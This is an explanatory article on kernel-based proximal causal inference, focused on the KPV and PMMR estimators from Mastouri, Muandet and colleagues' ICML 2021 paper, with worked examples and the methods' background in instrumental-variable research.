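# Krikamol Muandet and proximal causal learning with kernels

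## How can proxies reveal a causal effect when the confounder is hidden?

Afsaneh Mastouri, Yuchen Zhu, Limor Gultchin, Anna Korba, Ricardo Silva, Matt J. Kusner, Arthur Gretton and Krikamol Muandet presented *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. The paper addresses a common problem with observational data, where an unrecorded factor influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare, and the analyst has only two imperfect measurements of that factor. Earlier researchers had worked out conditions under which those measurements are enough to recover the treatment's effect. Mastouri and colleagues contributed two estimators, KPV and PMMR, that compute the effect without assuming linear relationships.

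### The hidden confounder and its two proxies

The paper's running example, which goes back to Deaner's *Proxy Controls and Panel Data* (2018), is about children who repeat a grade. Let A be whether a child repeats and Y the child's later maths score. Even if repeaters score lower, repeating may not be the cause, because a child with little willingness to learn (U) is more likely to repeat and would probably score lower anyway. U is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both treatment and outcome.

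The quantity of interest is E[Y | do(A=a)], the mean outcome if everyone received treatment level a. It is the average causal effect, which Mastouri and colleagues call the average treatment effect (ATE). The do(·) marks an intervention and distinguishes this quantity from E[Y | A=a], the mean outcome among people who happened to receive a. Moving everyone from a=0 to a=1 changes the mean outcome by E[Y | do(A=1)] − E[Y | do(A=0)].

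With U on file the calculation would be routine: find the mean outcome under treatment a for each value of U, then average over the values of U in the whole population. Schools keep no record of willingness to learn, but they do keep test scores, and the example uses two. W, the outcome proxy, is an earlier cognitive and behavioural test. Z, the treatment proxy, is a test after the decision about repeating. Z may have its own direct link to the treatment, and W its own direct link to the outcome, but never the reverse. Writing X for whatever covariates the data do contain, the assumptions are

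- Y ⊥ Z | A, U, X: among children with the same treatment, willingness and covariates, Z carries no further information about Y;
- W ⊥ (A, Z) | U, X: among children with the same willingness and covariates, W is unrelated both to repeating and to Z.

Neither assumption restricts the shape of any relationship, but both are demanding. For example, if the later test measures arithmetic skills that a child then uses in the final maths exam, Z has a path to Y that bypasses U. As Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings*, researchers cannot in general verify these assumptions from the observed data. They have to justify them using the timing of the measurements, the study design or knowledge of the subject.

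The method also requires that U and X together account for all the confounding, and it requires overlap. If no child with a high W repeated a grade, we could not learn from the data how repeating affects such children.

### The bridge function

Nothing in the method estimates U. The analyst looks instead for a bridge function h(a, x, w) that satisfies

E[Y | a, x, z] = ∫ h(a, x, w) p(w | a, x, z) dw

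for every a, x and z. Everything here except h is a feature of the observable data. The left side is the mean outcome among people with treatment a, covariates x and treatment proxy z, and p(w | a, x, z) is the distribution of W in that same group. With h in hand, the average causal effect is

E[Y | do(A=a)] = ∫ h(a, x, w) p(x, w) dx dw.

The only difference between the two formulas is that the equation averages h over the distribution for a particular group, while the answer averages it over the distribution for the whole population.

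Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved the underlying result in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*. The argument is short if one leaves out X. People in the group with treatment a and proxy value z still differ in U. Since Z carries no further information about Y once A and U are fixed, the group's mean outcome is an average of E[Y | a, U] over the values of U in the group. Since W depends on neither A nor Z once U is fixed, the group's mean of h(a, W) is an average of E[h(a, W) | U] over those same values. The equation makes the two averages equal, so the difference

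ℓ(U) = E[Y | a, U] − E[h(a, W) | U]

averages to zero in every z-group. If Z varies richly enough with U, only the zero function can do that. Then h(a, W) has the right mean at each value of U, and averaging over the population gives the causal effect. Several functions may solve the equation, and under these conditions all of them give the same effect.

The function h depends on w, a measurement that need not cause anything, and a single value h(a, w) need not be the mean outcome of any group of people, so h is not itself the causal effect.

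### A worked example

Let U be 1 for half of a population and 0 for the other half. Given U, A, Z and W are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.8 if U=1 and 0.2 if U=0. The mean outcome is A + 2U, so the treatment A raises it by 1.

Among the treated, 80 per cent have U=1, compared with 20 per cent of the untreated. Their mean outcomes are 2.6 and 0.4, so the raw difference is 2.2, more than twice the true effect. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same W, then averaging over W, reduces the difference to about 1.88. Adjusting for both W and Z in the same way reduces it to about 1.64, which leaves more than half of the original bias.

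Now solve for the bridge function. Among treated people, the probability that W=1 is 13/17 when z=1 and 1/2 when z=0, and the mean outcomes are 49/17 and 2. With a=1 the integral equation is therefore a pair of linear equations:

(4/17) h(1,0) + (13/17) h(1,1) = 49/17

(1/2) h(1,0) + (1/2) h(1,1) = 2

They give h(1,0) = 1/3 and h(1,1) = 11/3. The corresponding pair for a=0 gives −2/3 and 8/3, so h(a,0) = a − 2/3 and h(a,1) = a + 8/3. W equals 1 for half of the population, so the average of h over W is a + 1. This average is 2 with treatment and 1 without, and the difference is the true effect of 1.

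The value h(0,0) is negative, although no group in this population has a mean outcome below zero. This happens because W is a noisy proxy for U, so h must change more between values of W than the mean outcome changes between values of U. Moving from U=0 to U=1 raises the mean outcome by 2 but raises the chance that W=1 by only 0.6, so h must rise by 2/0.6 = 10/3 between w=0 and w=1.

Miao and colleagues give another form of the binary case, which can be used to check the result. The answer is a weighted average of the mean outcomes at z=1 and z=0, with weights chosen so that W has the same distribution in the mixture as in the whole population. For the treated, all the weight falls on z=0, because half the people there have W=1, just as in the population. Their mean outcome is 2, which matches the earlier result.

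### Proxies and instrumental variables

The older method for dealing with hidden confounding uses an instrumental variable, which shifts the treatment, is independent of the hidden confounder and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The independence is often hard to believe. Mastouri and colleagues give the example of a medicine that patients must pay for, where a candidate instrument such as education is linked to the outcome through social circumstances that nobody fully observes. A proxy must instead depend on the confounder, which makes candidates easier to find.

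The mathematics is still similar to that of instrumental-variable analysis, which also solves an integral equation. In instrumental-variable analysis, however, the unknown function is the causal effect of the treatment and needs no further averaging. In the proxy setting, as Deaner puts it, one group of proxies in effect serves as an instrument for the other.

The proxy approach drops the instrumental-variable assumption that Z is independent of U and adds new assumptions about W, but it still rules out a direct effect of Z on Y. Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, compare the approaches in a common linear model, where this condition is word for word the exclusion restriction on an instrument. Mastouri and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say that the proxy setting requires none of the three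 instrumental-variable assumptions.

Huang and McCartan re-analysed the effect of secret-police surveillance on protest in communist Poland. They used the number of local priests who worked for the secret police as both the instrument and the treatment proxy, and whether the area had once been under Russian occupation as the outcome proxy. Each standard deviation of surveillance reduced individual protest by an estimated 0.296 standard deviations with ordinary adjustment, 0.805 with the instrument and 0.627 with the proxies. They then computed the smallest violation of each method's assumptions, on a scale from 0 to 1, that could produce a bias as large as the estimate.

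| Method | Estimate | Smallest violation that could erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for observed covariates | −0.296 | 0.331 |
| Instrumental variable | −0.805 | 0.017 |
| Proxies | −0.627 | 0.011 |

The last column compares violations of different assumptions, and a low value is not evidence that the estimate is biased. But in this application, at least, the proxy estimate is robust only to very small violations of the proxy assumptions. An omitted confounder as strong as local wealth would imply a violation of about 0.09, about eight times the critical value.

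### Completeness

The derivation above assumed that Z varies "richly enough" with U. The formal condition, called completeness, is that for fixed a and x, if a square-integrable function ℓ satisfies E[ℓ(U) | a, x, z] = 0 at every z, then ℓ(U) must be zero. Z therefore carries some information about every feature of U.

For categorical variables, this is a condition on the rank of a matrix. Bozkurt and colleagues state that if U has K states, the table of probabilities of each proxy value given each state must have rank K. A pass/fail test therefore cannot serve as a proxy for a confounder with three levels. In the worked example, if Z were unrelated to U, the two equations would be identical and could not determine the two unknowns. For continuous variables, a standard sufficient case is a normal distribution of U given Z whose mean varies linearly with Z in as many independent directions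 as U has dimensions.

Dependence between Z and U is not enough. Mastouri and colleagues give a counterexample in which U is standard normal and Z = |U| + noise, with normal noise independent of U. Z then provides information about how far U lies from zero, but not about its sign. At any value of Z, u and −u are equally likely, so U and every other odd function of U average to zero.

In this example, a slight shift in the line of symmetry seems unlikely to restore completeness, although the paper suggests that it might and that such failures may therefore be unstable. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, prove that, subject to a technical condition, completeness fails for any proxy that is a many-to-one function of the confounder plus independent noise. A lopsided distribution of U does not help, because dividing an odd function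 that vanishes outside some bounded interval by the density of U gives a function whose positive and negative halves again cancel at every z.

A separate completeness condition, on Z relative to W, helps ensure that a bridge function exists. It is better read as one part of a sufficient set of conditions, although Mastouri and colleagues call it necessary in their appendix. For example, if U and W are binary and informative about each other while Z has three values, the condition fails but a bridge function still exists. Miao and colleagues combine the condition with regularity conditions, which roughly prevent the mean outcome from depending too heavily on patterns that carry over only weakly between W and Z.

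An analyst can in principle check that condition because Z and W are both in the data, but can't directly check completeness with respect to U, which is unobserved. For categorical proxies, Miao and colleagues offer a test of whether the matrix of probabilities of W given Z is invertible at each treatment level, but it assumes that U has no more categories than the proxies. In general, as *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) acknowledges, assuming completeness with respect to U relies on domain knowledge.

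Counting dimensions is a poor substitute for checking completeness, because proxies with enough dimensions can still miss a component of the confounder U, and one missed component is enough to break completeness. Every simulated dataset in *ProximalFM* (2026) has at least as many proxy dimensions as confounder dimensions. A proxy typically improved the prediction of U by 0.28 in explained variance, averaged over the components of U, but by only 0.05 for the component it captured worst. In roughly 60 per cent of datasets, the gain for the worst component was below 0.1, which the study treats as weak.

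### Invalid and weak proxies

A proxy is invalid if it violates an independence assumption. It is weak if completeness barely holds, so that the equation has a solution but the solution is hard to estimate from the data. Recent methods address both problems, though each has drawbacks.

*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) shows that an analyst with K candidate treatment proxies can identify the effect of a binary treatment if at least γ of them are valid, without knowing which. The valid ones need not be a majority. The analyst chooses γ and can vary it to see whether the estimate changes, since it should remain stable as long as γ does not exceed the true number of valid proxies. The result still requires an outcome proxy that is known to be valid. Yu and colleagues consider outcome proxies easier to find, because a treatment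 cannot affect an outcome measured before it.

Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023) instead assume a linear model in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* and use a penalised regression to select the valid candidates. The method compares candidates by the ratio of their association with Y to their association with W, holding the treatment and the other candidates fixed. Valid candidates all share one ratio. If three candidates give a ratio of 1 and a fourth gives 2, the fourth is probably invalid. If two give 1 and two give 2, the data cannot show which pair is valid. An extension also allows some outcome proxies to be invalid, which Yu and colleagues do not cover, but it requires the strong assumption of linearity.

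In the worked example, a weaker Z would make the slope of h more sensitive to sampling error. The slope is the gap in mean outcomes divided by the gap in the probability that W=1, which was 13/17 − 1/2, or about 0.26. If Z equalled 1 with probability 0.55 or 0.45, depending on U, instead of 0.8 or 0.2, the probability gap would shrink to about 0.04. A sampling error of 0.05 in the gap in mean outcomes would then shift the slope by 1.3 instead of 0.19.

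Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of weakness in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, though their method does not make the proxies stronger. Their index is the smallest singular value of a matrix that links chosen functions of Z to chosen functions of W, so it can be computed without observing U. The index enters their bound on the bias once, whereas it enters the usual bound twice. In one numerical study, the actual bias was 11.0, the usual bound was 572 and theirs was 21. They also construct confidence bands for a binary treatment's effect on the whole distribution of outcomes. These bands were conservative, covering the truth in 99.8 to 100 per cent of simulations against a nominal 95. A competing method covered it in 68 to 89 per cent.

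Another possibility is to build better proxies. *Contrastive Proxy Forests* (2026) learns both proxies from records that combine several types of data, using a separate pool of cases without treatments or outcomes. The method guarantees completeness under stated conditions, but it assumes that the data types already satisfy the independence restrictions. Vollmer and colleagues need only one proxy, but the analyst must know exactly how the confounder generates it. That may be realistic for a measuring instrument with a calibrated error, but it is hard to imagine when the confounder is willingness to learn.

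### Kernel tools

In the worked example, h had two unknown values for each treatment level. With continuous variables, the unknown is a whole function, and the equation becomes a Fredholm integral equation of the first kind, in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. The estimators of Mastouri and colleagues use kernel methods to limit this sensitivity.

A *kernel* k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

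A *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS) consists of all weighted sums of kernels k(xᵢ, ·) centred on different points xᵢ, along with the limits of those sums. The value of any function f in the space at a point x is the inner product f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩.

The *mean embedding* of a distribution is the average of k(X, ·) over that distribution, which is an element μ of the RKHS. It turns expectations into inner products, E[f(X)] = ⟨f, μ⟩. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, different distributions have different embeddings.

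A *conditional mean embedding* does the same for a conditional distribution. The embedding of W given a, x and z turns the integral in the bridge equation into an inner product with h, which avoids estimating the density p(w | a, x, z).

*Kernel ridge regression* fits a function f from the RKHS to data by minimising the mean squared error plus a penalty λ‖f‖² on its size. The solution is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data points, and solving a system of linear equations gives the weights.

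## How do the two kernel estimators work, and how do they differ?

Both estimators search an RKHS for a bridge function h and then average it over the observed values of W and X. They handle the integral in the bridge equation differently. KPV first estimates the distribution of W given A, Z and X, then fits h to the outcomes. PMMR skips that estimate and chooses h so that its errors show no pattern in A, Z and X.

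### KPV, stage 1: predicting the outcome proxy

The first sample has m₁ records of (a, x, z, w) and needs no outcomes. Its purpose is to estimate the conditional mean embedding of W for any a, x and z. If only the mean of W mattered, an ordinary regression of W on (a, x, z) would be enough. KPV runs the same kind of regression with the function k(wᵢ, ·) in place of the number wᵢ. Writing φ(a, x, z) for the kernel function centred on (a, x, z), it finds the linear operator C that minimises

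(1/m₁) Σᵢ ‖k(wᵢ, ·) − Cφ(aᵢ, xᵢ, zᵢ)‖² + λ₁‖C‖².

The solution is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the observed values of W:

μ̂(a, x, z) = Σᵢ Γᵢ(a, x, z) k(wᵢ, ·), with Γ(a, x, z) = (K₁ + m₁λ₁I)⁻¹ k₁(a, x, z).

K₁ is the m₁ × m₁ matrix of similarities between records, and k₁(a, x, z) lists each record's similarity to the point (a, x, z). Each similarity is the product of separate kernels for a, x and z.

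The estimated mean of any RKHS function f(W) in the group is then Σᵢ Γᵢ f(wᵢ). The weights can be negative and need not sum to one. In the binary example from the previous section, the kernel could equal 1 when two records share the same a and z, and 0 otherwise. Each of the N records in the cell of interest then gets the weight 1/(N + m₁λ₁), and all other records get zero. With 500 records and λ₁ = 0.01, about 170 records fall in the cell a=1, z=1. Each gets a weight of 1/175, so the weights sum to 0.97. In the cell a=1, z=0, which has about 80 records, they sum to 0.94. The penalty therefore shrinks the estimate more in cells with less data.

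### KPV, stage 2: fitting the bridge function

The second sample has m₂ records of (a, x, z, y), marked here with tildes, and needs no measurement of W. Writing Γᵢⱼ for the stage 1 weight of record i at the values (ãⱼ, x̃ⱼ, z̃ⱼ), KPV finds the h that minimises

(1/m₂) Σⱼ (ỹⱼ − Σᵢ Γᵢⱼ h(ãⱼ, x̃ⱼ, wᵢ))² + λ₂‖h‖².

The inner sum estimates the integral in the bridge equation. The treatment and covariates enter directly because every record in the second sample contains them, so only W has to be predicted.

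Among the treated in the binary example, regressing Y on the predicted probability that W=1 recovers the correct slope of h, 10/3. Regressing Y on W itself gives only 0.88, because noise in a regressor flattens the slope.

The last step averages the fitted function over n observations of (x, w):

β̂(a) = (1/n) Σₖ ĥ(a, xₖ, wₖ).

The original implementation splits the data between the two stages and uses all of it for the average, although an analyst may also use the same data throughout (Bozkurt, Zenati and colleagues, *Density Ratio-Free Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning*, 2025).

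Because neither stage needs W and Y together, the two samples can come from different studies. One school survey might record both proxy tests, and another might record the later test and the final maths score. Both surveys would have to record the treatment and covariates and sample the same population.

### Why KPV has so many coefficients

The stage 2 loss evaluates h at every combination of a pair (ãⱼ, x̃ⱼ) from the second sample with a value wᵢ from the first, which makes m₁ × m₂ points. By a standard result, the representer theorem, the minimiser of such a penalised loss is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the points where the loss evaluates the function. Hence

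ĥ(a, x, w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ k(wᵢ, w) k(ãⱼ, a) k(x̃ⱼ, x).

With m₁ = m₂ = 500, there are 250,000 unknown coefficients. Solving for them directly means inverting a 250,000 × 250,000 matrix, which would need about 500 gigabytes of memory to store in double precision.

The second sample contains only 500 outcomes, however, and the Woodbury matrix identity takes advantage of this. Stack the αᵢⱼ into one long vector α, and write the stage 2 predictions as Dᵀα and the penalty as λ₂αᵀEα. Then

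α = (DDᵀ + m₂λ₂E)⁻¹Dy = E⁻¹D(DᵀE⁻¹D + m₂λ₂I)⁻¹y.

The first expression inverts a matrix with m₁m₂ rows. In the second, the matrix in brackets has only m₂ rows, and Mastouri and colleagues show that E⁻¹D reduces to an arrangement of the stage 1 weights, so nobody has to invert E. The result is

αᵢⱼ = Γᵢⱼγⱼ, with γ = (S + m₂λ₂I)⁻¹y,

where S is the m₂ × m₂ matrix with entries ⟨μ̂ₚ, μ̂_q⟩ k(ãₚ, ã_q) k(x̃ₚ, x̃_q). Stage 2 is thus an ordinary kernel ridge regression in which two people are similar if they have similar treatments, covariates and predicted distributions of W.

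Mastouri and colleagues write that a correct solution needs m₁ × m₂ coefficients and that m₂ alone cannot express it. This is right for a sum of kernels centred on individual data points, but once stage 1 has fixed the weights Γ, their formula leaves only the m₂ numbers in γ to find. Bozkurt and colleagues use a version of KPV that optimises m₂ parameters from the start and describe it as more numerically stable. Stage 1 still requires inverting an m₁ × m₁ matrix, so the total computation grows roughly as m₁³ + m₂³.

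### PMMR: testing the residuals

PMMR starts from the residual Y − h(A, W, X). Once A, Z and X are fixed, the only remaining randomness in h comes from W, so the mean of h in a group is exactly the integral in the bridge equation. A function therefore solves the equation if and only if

E[Y − h(A, W, X) | A, Z, X] = 0

for almost every value of A, Z and X. This is a conditional moment restriction.

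The restriction requires the residual to average to zero within each group defined by Z, but not at each value of W. For treated people in the binary example, the correct h leaves a mean residual of 1.67 where W=0 and −0.78 where W=1, and these residuals cancel within each Z group. An ordinary regression on W would remove them and so get the wrong slope.

Write V for (A, Z, X). If the restriction holds, the residual has zero average product with every function g(V). PMMR looks for the worst violation among test functions g in the unit ball of an RKHS:

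R_k(h) = sup over ‖g‖ ≤ 1 of (E[(Y − h)g(V)])².

No search over g is necessary. Since g(V) = ⟨g, k(V, ·)⟩, the expectation equals the inner product of g with the single element E[(Y − h)k(V, ·)]. An inner product with a unit vector is largest when the two point in the same direction, so the supremum is the squared norm of that element. Expanding the square gives

R_k(h) = E[(Y − h)(Y′ − h′)k(V, V′)],

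where primes mark an independent copy of the variables, in effect a second person drawn from the same population. The objective is large when similar people have residuals of the same sign.

The test functions must be rich enough that R_k(h) is zero only if h solves the bridge equation. With the constant kernel k = 1, R_k would be the square of the overall mean residual, and many wrong functions would bring it to zero. To guarantee that only solutions do, Mastouri and colleagues require a kernel for which ∬ f(v)k(v, v′)f(v′) dv dv′ is positive for every nonzero square-integrable f. The Gaussian kernel satisfies this condition.

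The approach extends one that Zhang, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020) developed for instrumental variables in *Maximum Moment Restriction for Instrumental Variable Regression*. In the proxy setting, h and g share the variables A and X, but the derivation still works because the residual is a single number.

### PMMR: the solution

With n complete records, PMMR minimises

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − hᵢ)(yⱼ − hⱼ)k(vᵢ, vⱼ) + λ‖h‖².

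The double sum is a V-statistic, so it includes the pairs with i = j. A record is not independent of itself, so these pairs bias the estimate of R_k. With a Gaussian kernel, they add 1/n times the mean squared residual. This term pulls h slightly towards an ordinary regression on W, with an effect that fades as n grows. Leaving the pairs out would remove the bias, but the quadratic form in the residuals could then be negative.

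The representer theorem now gives one kernel per record, ĥ(a, w, x) = Σᵢ αᵢ l((aᵢ, wᵢ, xᵢ), (a, w, x)). Let L be the matrix of similarities in (a, w, x) and K the matrix of similarities in (a, z, x), which the paper calls W although W is also its name for the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = (LKL + λL)⁻¹LKy.

When L is invertible, this simplifies to (KL + λI)⁻¹Ky. Averaging ĥ over the observed (x, w) then gives the effect, as in KPV.

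The λ in this solution stands for n²λ in the objective, because the paper's derivation drops the factor 1/n². *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction* (2020) gives the exact version for instrumental variables, (LKL + n²λL)α = LKy. Bozkurt and colleagues multiply their λ by n instead. With 1,000 records, a λ copied from one formula to another could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or a million.

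Solving the system takes time proportional to n³. For larger samples, the paper's algorithm replaces K with a Nyström approximation, a low-rank matrix built from M of the records, and inverts only an M × M matrix.

### How the two objectives weight errors

Let r(v) = E[Y − h | V = v] be the mean residual in the group v. In the population, and without penalties, KPV minimises

E[(Y − E[h | V])²] = E[r(V)²] + E[Var(Y | V)].

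The last term is the variation of outcomes within groups, which does not depend on h. So KPV in effect minimises the mean squared conditional residual. PMMR combines the same residuals through the kernel:

R_k(h) = E[r(V)r(V′)k(V, V′)].

Mastouri and colleagues describe the KPV loss as an upper bound on E[r(V)²], which they treat as the PMMR loss. They prove in their appendix the stronger result that the gap between the KPV loss and E[r(V)²] is the same for every h. Treating E[r(V)²] as the PMMR loss is imprecise, however, because the PMMR loss, R_k, is zero for the same functions but generally ranks other functions differently.

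The binary example illustrates the difference, using calculations that are not in the paper but can be derived from its formulas. The kernel here equals 1 when two people share the same a and z, and 0 otherwise. The two cells in which a and z agree each have probability 0.34, and the other two each have probability 0.16. KPV weights the squared residuals by these probabilities. PMMR weights them by the probability that two independent people both fall in the cell, which is 0.34² = 0.1156 or 0.16² = 0.0256. A common cell therefore counts about twice as much as a rare one in KPV and 4.5 times as much in PMMR.

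The same h gives both methods zero residual in all four cells, so the weights do not matter if an exact fit is possible. They matter when a penalty prevents an exact fit, or when Z has more values than W and sampling noise makes the equations inconsistent. With an exact stage 1 and λ₂ = 0.01, KPV estimates an effect of 1.35, against a true effect of 1. PMMR estimates 1.51 if its penalty is reduced in proportion to the smaller total weight it gives the cells. For the treated, PMMR leaves a smaller residual than KPV in the common cell (0.12 against 0.14) and a larger one in the rare cell (0.08 against 0.05, in absolute value). These results do not show which method is better in general, because the PMMR weights depend on the kernel. Dividing the kernel used here by the cell's probability would make the PMMR weights identical to KPV's.

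With a Gaussian kernel, PMMR also combines residuals from neighbouring groups. Errors largely cancel if they change sign over short distances, but add up if they keep the same sign over a wide region. The bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, determines which distances count as short.

*Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) adds weights to the second stage of KPV, so that residuals count more where they matter for choosing a treatment. It leaves stage 1 unweighted because that stage only estimates the distribution of W. With equal weights, the method reduces to ordinary KPV. *The Variational Method of Moments* (2020) shows that the V-statistic objective behind PMMR, without the penalty on h, is the limit of a broader family of objectives as their regularisation becomes infinite. It also notes that Zhang and colleagues proved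 that their instrumental-variable estimators are consistent and asymptotically normal, but not that they are efficient (have the smallest attainable variance in large samples).

### Data, cost and tuning

| | KPV | PMMR |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Two ridge regressions | One penalised fit |
| Data | (a, x, z, w) and (a, x, z, y), possibly from separate samples | One joint sample of (a, x, z, w, y) |
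| Coefficients in h | m₁ × m₂, of which m₂ are free after stage 1 | n |
| Matrices to invert | m₁ × m₁ and m₂ × m₂ | n × n, or M × M with the Nyström approximation |
| Penalties | λ₁ and λ₂ | λ |
| Choice of penalties | Leave-one-out error, separately for each stage | Error on held-out data |
| Main tuning problem | The best λ₂ depends on λ₁ | No systematic choice of the test-function kernel |

PMMR needs a joint sample because its implementation computes a residual for each person. The paper's appendix, however, rewrites R_k as the squared distance between E[Y k(V, ·)], which does not involve W, and E[h k(V, ·)], which does not involve Y. An analyst could in principle estimate these two expectations from separate samples, although the paper's algorithm does not.

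With 1,000 records split evenly, KPV inverts two 500 × 500 matrices, while PMMR without the approximation inverts one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so KPV's inversions take about a quarter as much. Both methods are manageable at this size, but a full kernel matrix for 100,000 records would occupy about 80 gigabytes. *ProximalFM* cites the memory that kernel matrices require and the need to retune each method for every dataset as reasons to use a pre-trained model instead.

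For KPV, Mastouri and colleagues start each kernel's bandwidth at the median distance between data points and search a narrow range around it. They choose λ₁ to predict the features of W well and then λ₂ to predict Y well, using a formula that gives the leave-one-out error without refitting the model for each record. They acknowledge that this procedure treats the two choices as independent when they are not. In the binary example with λ₁ = 0.01 and 500 records, for example, the stage 1 weights in the rare cells sum to 0.94. A stage 2 fit with no penalty and no sampling noise would compensate by making h too large, and would estimate the effect as 1.06 instead of 1. This mistake would not show up in the stage 2 validation error, because h would still predict the outcomes perfectly from the shrunken embeddings.

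The harder choice in PMMR is the bandwidth of the test-function kernel. If the bandwidth is very large, all entries of K approach 1 and PMMR checks little more than the overall mean residual. If it is very small and no two records coincide, K approaches the identity matrix and the solution approaches α = (L + λI)⁻¹y, which is ordinary kernel ridge regression of Y on A, W and X. This regression treats W as if it were the confounder. In the binary example, adjusting for W in this way gave an effect of 1.88.

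It is hard to choose the bandwidth using validation data, because changing the kernel also changes the objective used to compare candidates. Mastouri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic method beyond the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between data points. *Instrument Space Selection for Kernel Maximum Moment Restriction* (2021) addresses how to choose the test functions, but only for instrumental-variable regression.

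The paper is also inconsistent about the rest of the PMMR tuning. According to the main text, gradient descent tunes λ and the bandwidths for h, with λ starting at a random value and the bandwidths at the values given by the median heuristic. According to the appendix, the median heuristic fixes all the bandwidths, and a grid search picks λ from 50 values between about 0.000005 and 0.25, using the V-statistic on held-out data. Anyone repeating the paper's experiments would have to check the released code to see which procedure Mastouri and colleagues used.

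## What did Muandet bring to the paper, and where does it stand in kernel causal inference?

Krikamol Muandet came to causal inference from kernel methods, the subject of his doctorate under Bernhard Schölkopf. He was the first author of a 2017 review of kernel mean embeddings, which Mastouri and colleagues cite for background. He led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen from 2018 to 2022, and the ICML paper appeared during that time. According to CISPA, a German research centre for information security, he joined its faculty in 2022 and has had tenure since 2026.

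Muandet aims to bridge the gap between randomised experiments and inference from data, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's undated profile, *Krikamol Muandet*. CISPA's page on his group describes an interest in how causal relationships could improve machine-learning models and how machine learning could help estimate causal effects in complex settings. The page lists hidden confounders among the problems and proxy variables among the tools.

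The ICML paper marks two pairs of equal contributors, Mastouri and Zhu at the front of the author list and Arthur Gretton and Muandet at the end. Its acknowledgments cover only funding, so they don't show who did what. Of the eight authors, only Gretton co-wrote the kernel method that KPV adapts, and only Muandet co-wrote the two papers on which PMMR builds. It is plausible that Muandet contributed PMMR, the moment-restriction half, but this is an inference from those earlier papers. The two halves were not separate projects, since the proof of PMMR's convergence rate has much the same structure as KPV's.

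### From conditional mean embeddings to KPV

The classical instrumental-variable method, two-stage least squares, first predicts the treatment from the instrument and then regresses the outcome on the prediction. This works if the effect is linear. But if the outcome depends on the square of the treatment, the second stage requires the mean of the square, which depends on the treatment's variance as well as its mean. Other nonlinear effects require other features of the treatment's distribution.

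A conditional mean embedding supplies all of these features at once. Singh, Sahani and Gretton (2019), in *Kernel Instrumental Variable Regression*, used one for the first stage and kernel ridge regression for the second. They proved that this method, KIV, is consistent, and worked out how to divide the data between the stages. An equal split is not always best, because one stage may be harder than the other. KIV assumes that the outcome is a function of the treatment plus an error that averages to zero at every value of the instrument.

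KPV moves this procedure to the proxy setting. It predicts only W in the first stage and uses the observed treatment in the second. Mastouri and colleagues explain why running KIV with (A, W) as the treatment and (A, Z) as the instrument fails. The first stage would have to predict A from itself, so the correct answer would be the identity operator. KIV's theory covers only operators whose squared size, summed over all directions in the RKHS, is finite. The identity has size 1 in every direction, and with a Gaussian kernel on a continuous treatment there are infinitely many directions. The ridge penalty would also shrink the predicted treatment features, even though the data contain the treatment exactly.

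KPV also draws substantially on the work of Deaner, who had already proposed a two-stage proxy regression with a finite set of basis functions. Mastouri and colleagues describe their second-stage solution as the precise adaptation of his formula to infinitely many features.

### From a specification test to PMMR

The work on conditional moment restrictions began with a statistical test. Economists often want to know whether a fitted model satisfies such a restriction, and checking only a few test functions can miss a violation. Suppose V is standard normal and the mean residual at V=v is v² − 1. The residual then averages to zero, and so does its product with V, so the test functions 1 and v fail to detect the violation.

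Bierens had constructed tests that detect every violation of a conditional moment restriction in large samples, but the analyst has to choose their weighting functions. In *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction*, Muandet, Wittawat Jitkrittum and Jonas Kübler proved that the unit ball of a suitable RKHS contains enough test functions to detect any violation, and that the largest violation over this ball has a closed form. Their paper is about testing, but it mentions estimation as a further use of the idea. The analyst still has to choose a kernel, a problem that carried over to PMMR.

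Zhang and colleagues, including Muandet and Schölkopf, turned the test statistic into a loss function for instrumental-variable regression. The test checks whether a fitted function's violation is larger than chance would produce. Their method, MMR-IV, instead searches for the function with the smallest violation. Some competing methods used neural networks as test functions, so they had to alternate between improving the model and finding worse violations. MMR-IV needs only one minimisation, which has a closed-form solution if the unknown function lies in an RKHS. Zhang and colleagues also gave a version that represents the function with a neural network.

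This simplicity reduces statistical efficiency. The MMR-IV loss is a generalised method of moments objective that leaves the moments unweighted in the RKHS. The optimal version gives less weight to moments with noisier estimates, which requires estimating the moments' covariance.

PMMR applies the same loss to the bridge function. Miao and Deaner had already written the proxy problem as a conditional moment restriction, so the new part was the kernel solution. Mastouri and colleagues also allowed h and the test functions to share variables, and they added a convergence rate, which Zhang and colleagues had not given for MMR-IV. Under their assumptions, the error of ĥ in the RKHS norm is of order

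n^(−½ min(γ/(γ+2), ½)),

where γ measures how smooth h is. The rate stops improving at γ=2, where it equals n^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data.

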